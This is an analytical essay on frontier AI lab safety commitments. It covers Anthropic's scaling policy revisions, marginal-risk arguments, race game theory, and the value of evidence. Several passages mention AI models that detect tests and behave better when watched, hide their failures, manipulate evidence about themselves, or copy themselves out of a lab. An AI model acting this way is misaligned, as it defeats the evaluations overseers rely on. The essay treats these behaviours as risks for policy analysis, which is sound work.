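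A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner reports that in November 2026 the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models, and was "evaluating the implications". It may soon have to decide whether one of these situations applies. According to the appendix, the company will often lack the information to tell.

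In the running example, the old order and the new one can describe the same policy: Strict if rivals match and Trigger if they don't. The difference appears when the lab can't tell whether rivals match. It will then stay strict if it started strict and needs evidence to relax, or stay lower if it started lower and needs strong evidence to tighten. Evidence about rivals is usually poor, so the starting point may matter more than the condition. Minimax regret doesn't favour either default here, since the worst mistake loses 45 points either way. But a needlessly lax lab makes its worst mistake in Hard, so anyone who thinks a catastrophe is much worse than the table implies should want the lab to start strict.

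### Marginal risk

These clauses depend heavily on marginal risk, the risk one lab adds to what other labs' systems already pose. Suppose five labs each have a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. If one lab withdraws its system, that chance falls to 34%, so each lab can truthfully say that it adds less than 7 percentage points.

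If each system instead has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 97%, and one lab's withdrawal lowers it only to 94%. Each lab's marginal risk has fallen to about 3 points, even though each system is five times as dangerous as before. A lab that looks only at marginal risk will therefore find it easiest to justify going ahead when the industry as a whole is most dangerous. OpenAI's condition about overall risk has the same weakness.

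Anthropic requires extra steps before it relies on this reasoning. If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk its own actions add, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. Its risk report must include this comparison and how it affected the decision, along with the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also explicitly approve the report.

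Williams and Freund point out that a lab that promises to pause but has an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. Board approval makes it harder for two executives to act on that incentive by themselves. But Anthropic's own staff draft the report, and they have to judge rivals whose safeguards they mostly can't see.

### "If we stop, others set the pace"

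Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The running example partly supports this, because halting alone is a bad choice in every scenario. But it doesn't support abandoning ordinary safeguards, because even when rivals race, Trigger scores 20 points more than Proceed in the Intermediate scenario and 8 more in the Hard scenario.

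The argument also treats the rivals' speed as fixed, although a leading lab affects it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence causes others to race. If that is right, a lab that slows down also reduces the pressure on its rivals to race, and the racing scores understate the value of caution.

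Every other lab can make the same argument. Three labs might each be willing to stop if the other two do. But each sees the others continuing and concludes that pausing alone would achieve nothing, so all three continue, confirming what each believed about the others. Each may be right about what pausing alone would achieve, but that doesn't show that all three should continue, and it gives them a reason to seek an agreement.

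In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Both would respond to what rivals do, but they disagree about what to do before knowing whether rivals will cooperate.

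Short delays by one lab seem to change little. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Delays this short offer little protection, but they also give up little of a lab's lead, so the fear of falling behind is a poor reason to refuse them.

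### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner chose. A safe result is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e measures how much the teams mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

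Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives that team an expected value of about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore keeps its lead only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams consider losing less bad than a disaster (e = 0.4), the leader can maintain 0.5. Anthropic's promise to be more careful while it has a significant lead follows similar logic. In the model, though, disaster becomes more likely overall when teams know each other's capabilities. Labs would therefore do better to show each other their safeguards than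 their progress, though Appendix A depends on evidence about both.

People often call a race between AI labs a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts, disputed this in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), arguing that winning may not be worth much if the winner is likely to lose control of its AI.

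An example with invented payoffs shows how the answer depends on the risk of catastrophe. Two labs each choose to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each gets 60. If only one races and its AI stays under control, the racing lab gets 100 and the careful lab gets 20. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each gets 50 on average. A catastrophe gives both labs 0. The table shows each lab's expected payoff.

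| Risk if one races / both race | Racing against a careful lab | Both careful | Both racing | Careful against a racing lab | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 30% | 80 | 60 | 35 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% / 60% | 50 | 60 | 20 | 10 | Assurance game |
| 50% / 85% | 50 | 60 | 7.5 | 10 | Caution always pays |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to match a rival's caution achieves nothing unless someone can enforce it, because each lab gains by breaking it. In the assurance game, each lab prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be, so a believable conditional promise may be enough. With these payoffs, a lab no longer gains by racing against a careful rival once the risk passes 40%.

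The labs may also disagree about the risk. Suppose an optimistic lab expects the figures for the prisoner's dilemma and a pessimistic one expects those for the assurance game. The optimistic lab races whatever the other does. The pessimistic lab would prefer that both be careful, but it races too once it sees that the other won't hold back. One optimist can therefore start a race, and informed people disagree about alignment by much more than these two labs do. Commercial pressure can make things worse, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found.

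### The coordination gap

AI labs don't know which level of capability is dangerous, and this kind of uncertainty can destroy cooperation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, or how bad failure would be, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Each player expected less from the others and so gave less.

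Mengesha's main complaint is that labs' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how labs, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The policies have triggers for each lab's own decisions, but there is no agreement on what everyone would do if, say, a model copied itself out of a lab but couldn't improve itself further. Preparation for such events is a public good, because everyone benefits from it while the burden falls on the lab that slows down or keeps resources in reserve. Mengesha welcomes the conditional and open form of the clauses about rivals, but objects that they only relax a lab's commitments and do nothing to reduce the harm.

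Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to a shared list of scenarios. Labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. They would not need to agree on any probabilities, since each would describe only its own response. A lab might have to post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its declared trigger occurred. Labs with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or publicly funded computing.

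Such a registry could help with both requirements of a conditional promise, because rivals could read each other's plans and a bond would give them some reason to believe what they read. Someone would still have to verify that a trigger had occurred, which was difficult with Anthropic's threshold even for evaluators who had seen the private data. Labs also have reasons to resist, as Mengesha acknowledges, because vague commitments leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

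## Commitments that depend on later evidence

A lab can also make a promise, such as Trigger, that depends on evidence about its own systems. The lab then doesn't have to decide today how hard alignment is, because it has said what it will do if a certain sign appears.

Planners call the thing they watch a signpost, and the level at which they act a trigger. For the water agency in Southern California, the signpost could be the five-year average of its reserves. A trigger has to leave enough time to act, which is easy to underestimate. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 100 on some scale and each month's models score 2 points higher. If new safeguards take six months to build, the lab has to start building them at 88. If progress speeds up to 4 points a month, it has to start at 76. If test results also arrive three months late, it has to start at a reported score of 64. A trigger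 that was safe when the lab set it can therefore be far too late a year later.

Flood planners arrange such decisions in sequence using a method called adaptive policy pathways. For each measure, they work out what conditions would make it no longer good enough and which other measures could then replace it. They map these options to show which early choices rule out later ones. London's plan for the Thames estuary works this way, with several options for the end of the century still open, including a new barrier. After a ten-year review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the present barrier from 2065 to 2050.

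An AI lab could draw a similar map. It might begin with Trigger, move to Strict if its testers find too few of the faults that colleagues have planted in models, and move to Halt if nobody can produce a convincing safety argument. The lab can quickly relax from Strict to Trigger, but tightening from Trigger to Strict achieves little if someone has already stolen a dangerous model.

### What waiting is worth

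In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible step has an easily overlooked drawback, because it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Keeping that chance has value even for someone with no aversion to risk, and this value is called option value.

This example uses the original scores, in which rivals adopt comparable rules, and assumes the lab will learn in a year which scenario is true. If the lab starts with Strict, it can then switch to the best policy for that scenario, for an expected value of 85.25 minus the points lost to a year's delay. If it starts with Trigger, it can relax to Proceed in Easy and keep Trigger in Intermediate, but in Hard the harm is already done and the score stays at 15, so the expected value is 78.5. Starting with Strict is therefore better if the delay loses less than 6.75 points, although Trigger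 beats Strict by 9.75 points if the lab has to choose permanently at the start.

The lab gets this benefit only if the year brings evidence. If it learns nothing, it bears the downsides of delay without being better able to choose. Some of the harms of waiting are irreversible too. Patients may die whom an earlier cure would have saved, and a lab that loses its lead to a careless rival may never regain it. So option value doesn't automatically favour caution, and a lab has to ask which choices each course would close off and how much it expects to learn before it needs them.

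### What evidence is worth

The most that any evidence could be worth is the gain from knowing the true scenario before choosing:

Σ p(s) × max over c of w(c, s) − max over c of EV(c) = 85.25 − 73.5 = 11.75.

Of these 11.75 points, 5 come from learning that alignment is easy, which lets the lab choose Proceed, and 6.75 from learning that it is hard, which lets the lab choose Halt. Learning that the Intermediate scenario is true adds nothing, because the lab would have chosen Trigger anyway. If a research programme loses more than 11.75 points through delay and lost benefits, it can't be worthwhile on these grounds, however good the research is.

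Real research is fallible. For example, the lab might run a programme that raises an alarm with probability 5% in Easy, 60% in Intermediate and 30% in Hard, where the alarm is less likely than in Intermediate because failures are hidden. To update its probabilities after seeing the result, the lab multiplies each scenario's original probability by the chance of that result in that scenario, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. The table shows this programme and a better one, which raises the alarm in Hard 90% of the time.

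| Alarm rate in Hard | Result | Chance of this result | Easy / Intermediate / Hard afterwards | Trigger | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Alarm | 28% | 8.9 / 75.0 / 16.1 | **66.7** | 61.4 |
| 30% | All-clear | 72% | 66.0 / 19.4 / 14.6 | **76.1** | 64.7 |
| 90% | Alarm | 37% | 6.8 / 56.8 / 36.5 | 54.1 | **56.2** |
| 90% | All-clear | 63% | 75.4 / 22.2 / 2.4 | **84.9** | 68.2 |

The weaker programme has no value for this decision, because Trigger has the highest expected value of the four policies whether or not the alarm goes off. The lab would learn a good deal about Easy and Intermediate, but the probability of Hard would hardly change. An all-clear would lower it only from 15% to 14.6%. Repeating the tests won't help much if a model that hides its failures once will hide them every time.

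With the better programme, an alarm switches the choice to Strict, which is then 2.1 points ahead. The alarm goes off 37% of the time, so the programme is worth about 0.8 points. Strict wins after an alarm even though the probability of Hard is only 36.5%, below the usual switching point of 39%, because the alarm also makes Easy unlikely, and Easy is where Strict gives up the most. If the alarm rates in the other two scenarios stay the same, the programme has to detect Hard more than 69% of the time to be worth anything.

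Even if the programme always raised an alarm in Hard, its value would rise only to 1.15 points, because many alarms would still occur in Intermediate. The lab would gain more from a programme that distinguished the two scenarios better. If the alarm rate were 90% in Hard but only 10% in Intermediate, an alarm would raise the probability of Hard to 69%, the lab would switch to Halt, and the programme would be worth 2.75 points.

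Tests that miss the hard scenario can't guide the choice between these policies, however well they work in other scenarios. Models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the alarm rate falls in Hard, where the lab most needs it to be high. Before spending more on tests, the lab should estimate how often they would catch a model that was trying to pass.

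### Safeguards without proof of danger

The evidence that a commitment depends on can be unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to stop people from getting extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but its policy required them for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the danger threshold. It had been able to show this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not for Claude Opus 4.

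The measures had fairly minor drawbacks and were easy to reverse. Automated classifiers monitored users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of dangerous information. This required some extra computing and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy the very large file of weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

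Nine months later, the lab still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models knew enough biology to pass the readily available tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low. They couldn't show that it was high either, because a model can pass a biology test without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. In practice, the threshold was a wide range rather than the sharp line it had seemed, and a model could stay within that range for most of a year.

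Acting on the signpost also didn't guarantee that the protection worked. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A lab that relies on triggers has to keep checking that its response works, as well as monitoring the signpost.

### The threshold for automated research

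Anthropic has had even more trouble telling whether its models have reached its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026, the company published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way. On most of its autonomy tests, models already scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the argument therefore depended heavily on whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

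Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had found that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

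Anthropic redefined the threshold during 2026. By July, it would be met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress reached double its earlier pace and the automation of research was a plausible major cause. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubling would raise that year's gain to 81-fold.

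Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in the year, which is three times the normal pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that the two matter about equally, so researchers would have to work about nine times as fast to make up for a fixed supply of computing. Her rough estimate is tenfold, after allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. A lab that tracked how fast its researchers worked would see a large change well before progress doubled, but it would be relying on the kind of self-report that METR criticised in its review of the February report.

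Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but the private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR judged that the models of July 15 might plausibly have crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

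More data didn't settle the matter. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter most for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

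Outsiders see the evidence later than the lab does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

The lab can also be late to recognize an acceleration. On October 26 Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On November 9 it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on the progress it expected. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about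 where the research is heading.

Acting on expected progress solves the problem of late indicators, but it makes the promise harder to check. METR could examine the acceleration already visible in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models. A lab could use both kinds of signpost, with a forecast that starts preparations early and a measured result that obliges it to act even if its forecasters disagree. It also has to commit to a definite action when a signpost is reached. According to Williams and Freund, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a commitment, since removed, to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time.

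### Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't show whether a risk is high or low, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Trigger, the lab continues until someone shows that the risk is high, whereas Strict requires it to stop until someone shows that the risk is low.

Three labs could publish the same threshold of 2 and still respond differently to METR's estimate of 1.9, which had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A lab that had to act unless it could rule out a doubling would have acted, because the interval extended above 2. A lab that acted on its best estimate would narrowly have carried on. A lab that waited until it was confident of a doubling would also have carried on, because the bottom of the interval was well below 2. If the uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the estimate, the first lab would act once its best estimate passed about 1.4, and the third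 only at about 2.5.

Each decision rule assigns the burden differently. The table shows what someone would have to establish for the lab to choose Trigger over Strict.

| Rule | What the lab would need to show about Hard |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Its probability is below about 39% |
| Lowest expected value across a range of probabilities | The top of the credible range is below about 39% |
| Robust satisficing with a floor of 30 | It is not a realistic scenario |
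| Maximin | It is impossible |
| Minimax regret, with Halt on the list | It is impossible |

The first two rows assume that Easy and Intermediate stay in the ratio 10:7. Info-gap analysis also quantifies the lab's burden of proof. If the lab requires an expected value of 60, it can rely on Trigger if it can show that Hard is less than about 35% likely.

Maximin and minimax regret ignore how probable each scenario is, so they don't respond to evidence that makes a scenario less likely without ruling it out. After an all-clear from the better research programme, the probability of Hard is only 2.4%, but both rules still select Strict, which gives up nearly 17 points of expected value. These rules are poor guides to a commitment that is supposed to change with the evidence, unless the lab decides in advance how improbable a scenario must become before it is excluded.

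Under expected value, the burden of proof depends on how much the response sacrifices. Suppose a safeguard sacrifices C points of value and would prevent a loss of L points if the danger is real. It is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above C/L. If L is 50, that probability has to be above 2% when C is 1, and above 40% when C is 20. This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in May 2025, since classifiers and security controls are a small sacrifice compared with an attack using biological weapons. The same evidence would not have justified halting all development. In this two-way choice, minimax regret selects the safeguard whenever L is more than twice C, as expected value would if the probability of danger were 50%.

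There is a practical reason to put more of the burden of proof on the lab than this formula does. If critics have to prove danger, the lab benefits from not looking for it, and the critics can't easily look for themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from the companies. Requiring the lab to show safety gives it a reason to run better tests and let outsiders see the results.

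The objection is that a lab may never be able to show that its models are safe. Strict then turns into Halt, and the world loses 50 points if alignment was easy all along. The burden of proof should probably depend on the step. Reasonable doubt about safety should be enough to require measures that are easy to adopt and reverse. For a step that nobody can undo, such as releasing a model's weights, the lab should have to make the case for going ahead. For cases in between, the lab can set a deadline when it makes the commitment, so that the stricter safeguards apply by default if the evidence is still ambiguous after, say, six months.

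Someone also has to judge whether the case is good enough. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as one. It would prefer third parties to decide. It also wants the standard of evidence to become very high once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because by then the systems being assessed might be able to manipulate the evidence about themselves.

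## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Most revisions adjusted details, but version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause and changed how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. No version mentions satisficing or expected value, so matching the policy to a decision rule requires interpretation, and some clauses don't match well.

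### A limit on the company's own risk

Anthropic's first commitments, designed in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required a higher level for more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, says the company was adopting these rules unilaterally. It describes as perhaps their most notable part a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

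A lab with this rule is satisficing, because it sets a limit on risk and holds back any model that exceeds it, however valuable the model is. Anthropic later described its old policy in much the same way, saying it had aimed to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same.

Anthropic's policy only loosely fits the "good enough in every scenario" approach. Unlike aviation and nuclear regulators, Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable" risk. It also left the safeguards for its highest safety levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more, so its minimum standard was clearest for models that were not yet very dangerous. The policy made exceptions for reckless or careless rivals, so its commitments always depended partly on what others did.

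The policy also set its thresholds by what a model could do, whereas a satisficer in the running example checks a policy against each possible difficulty of alignment. Version 1 relied on tests that Anthropic had specified in advance, which made the policy a form of Trigger. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. This is closer to Strict, but the argument was about the model's abilities and only indirectly about its alignment.

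Version 2.0 loosened other parts of the policy. Anthropic had been testing its models every three months and now allowed six months between tests. It dropped a requirement to show a sixfold safety margin in some tests. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now prompt further evaluation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It said, for example, that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them.

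Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates also lists the company's lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most, which is plausible for the models of 2024. But it responded to the late tests and the missing margin partly by relaxing the rules it had not met.

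In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it released version 2.2 of the policy, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that danger. Even if that is right, a standard is not a very firm minimum if the lab can narrow it in the month the standard first applies.

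### Version 3.0 and the weighing of benefits

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave the old policy a mixed review. The need to comply had pushed the company to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade them, and politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

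The company also doubted that it could meet its higher levels alone. RAND had described a security standard, SL5, that should stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and had judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its top levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it chose to promise less instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists, for each dangerous capability, what the company plans to do regardless of others and what the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for AI that automates AI research. Under the industry list, every developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, can use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to start ambitious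 security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its attacks on its own safeguards and publish the results. This work may not be enough to make the world as safe as the industry list describes, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee that on its own.

The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether, and if so why, the benefits of its models justify the risks. This requirement is the part of the policy that most resembles expected-value reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the "expected harm" from known misalignment is low, and that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The second claim is close to saying that the Hard scenario has a low probability. A lab that applied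 a floor in every realistic scenario could use such a claim only if the probability was low enough to drop the scenario altogether.

A true expected-value calculation would need stated probabilities and a common scale for benefits and harms, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to provide either. "Very unlikely" could mean 1% or 10%. If a catastrophe is 100 points worse than the running example assumes, the lab should switch from Trigger to Strict when Hard is about 11% likely. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10% would have little confidence in the result, because 10% is so close to that threshold.

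The third version also keeps some minimum standards. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones, without weighing the benefits again each time. Its list for the industry sets a more demanding minimum, which Anthropic's commitments about competitors require it to meet in some circumstances. The third version is best read as a combination of a minimum set of safeguards, a judgement about risks and benefits above that minimum, and a much higher standard that takes effect when others act.

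### Karnofsky's case for promising less

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, publicly defended the new version. His central point was that a rigid promise can keep a lab on the right course when it is tempted to stray, but can also hold it to a course that has turned out to be wrong. The 2023 policy had to rely on guesses about which abilities would be dangerous, which safeguards would work and what governments would be doing, and some of those guesses were bad.

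A rigid promise can also distort the judgement it depends on. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a requirement the company can't meet, its staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky thought the old policy had created some wrong incentives, including around its threshold for help with weapons. A lab that has to describe the risk but doesn't have to stop may describe it more honestly.

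He therefore wanted goals that were ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An ambitious goal makes people work harder. An achievable one doesn't depend on an unlikely technical breakthrough or on rivals' cooperation. A robustly beneficial one is worth pursuing across a wide range of futures, including those in which the drafters were wrong about AI. To find such goals, the drafters asked in which futures they would regret making the commitment.

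Karnofsky also made a political argument. He might have favoured something stricter if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it as much as safety required. He saw no such support, and feared that a lab that overreached would suffer for it. He had hoped that if-then commitments would lead to regulation, with escape clauses in the meantime for a lab whose rivals ignored them. By his account, a unilateral pause was never the main idea. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to one, and that the company was responsible for that.

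The new policy puts his goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal the company set in February, to build an internal method for getting around the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find weaknesses at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 and was only moderately confident that it would succeed. It reported success in October 2026, after comparing the method with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers since April.

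This goal meets Karnofsky's standard rather well. Better attacks on a lab's own safeguards are useful whether alignment is easy or hard and whether or not rivals copy them. But a lab can achieve every goal of this kind and still be unsafe. Stronger classifiers against weapons questions, for example, do little about the hidden failures in Hard. Robust satisficing requires a policy to be good enough in each scenario, whereas a robustly beneficial goal only has to make each scenario somewhat better. Requiring goals to be "achievable" widens this gap, because what a lab can do may fall well short of what safety requires.

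### A regret test for promises

The drafters' question is a regret test that compares making a binding promise with staying free. In the running example, suppose the hypothetical lab would follow Trigger if left free, but a binding promise would hold it to Strict whatever its rivals did.

| State of the world | Free lab (Trigger) | Bound lab (Strict) | Regret at having promised | Regret at not having promised |
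|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, rivals matching | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Intermediate, rivals matching | 75 | 65 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard, rivals matching | 15 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Easy, rivals racing | 80 | 50 | **30** | 0 |
| Intermediate, rivals racing | 55 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Hard, rivals racing | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Large numbers in the fourth column mark the scenarios in which a lab would wish it had not committed. The largest is for the scenario in which alignment is easy and rivals race. A unilateral pause looks foolish in that kind of world, because the careful lab has held itself back for no benefit.

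Minimax regret also uses the last column, because the lab may regret staying free too. The largest regret is 30 for promising and 25 for not promising, so the test narrowly supports Karnofsky. The result would reverse if Trigger scored less than 10, instead of 15, when alignment is hard and rivals match. The test would therefore favor keeping the promise for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is even slightly worse than the table implies.

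A conditional promise again does better than an unconditional promise or none. If the lab commits to Strict only when rivals match it, the largest regret from promising falls to 20, below the 25 for not promising. By this test, the lab therefore has a reason to drop an unconditional promise and an equally good reason to replace it with a firm conditional one.

The case for the conditional promise is stronger if a lab that is free to choose would give in to commercial pressure and follow Proceed. The largest regrets are then 30 for making the conditional promise and 40 for making none. Drafters who assume they will behave well when free to choose are likely to leave out this possibility, which is the main reason for making a promise at all.

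### What the critics said

Critics answered that a promise is not a commitment if whoever made it can rewrite it. They argued that Anthropic's leaders would change the policy if they thought a pause was a bad idea, so a pause always depended on whether the leaders wanted one. One critic thought the company should have called the policy an internal document, published for openness, and told people not to rely on it.

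Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or get consent from anyone outside the company. Five of the policy's nine versions appeared in less than five months of 2026.

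Karnofsky replied that he had always regarded the original policy as a first version. He said that large projects he had worked on had often changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have expected the same of a completely new kind of risk management. The company had also said from early on that the policy was a living document. But critics had taken that to mean Anthropic would adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not that it would remove the if-then structure, which many of them saw as the whole point of the policy.

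The critics are right about this, though a revisable promise can still do some good. Anthropic had to win over its board and face public criticism before it could drop the pause, and by then the old rules had led it to build safeguards. But the penalty for rewriting a promise stays about the same while the gain from breaking it grows as competition between labs tightens, so the promise is strongest when little depends on it. Requiring a year's public notice before any weakening of the policy took effect would help, because a lab could still correct its mistakes but couldn't escape a pause as soon as it became burdensome.

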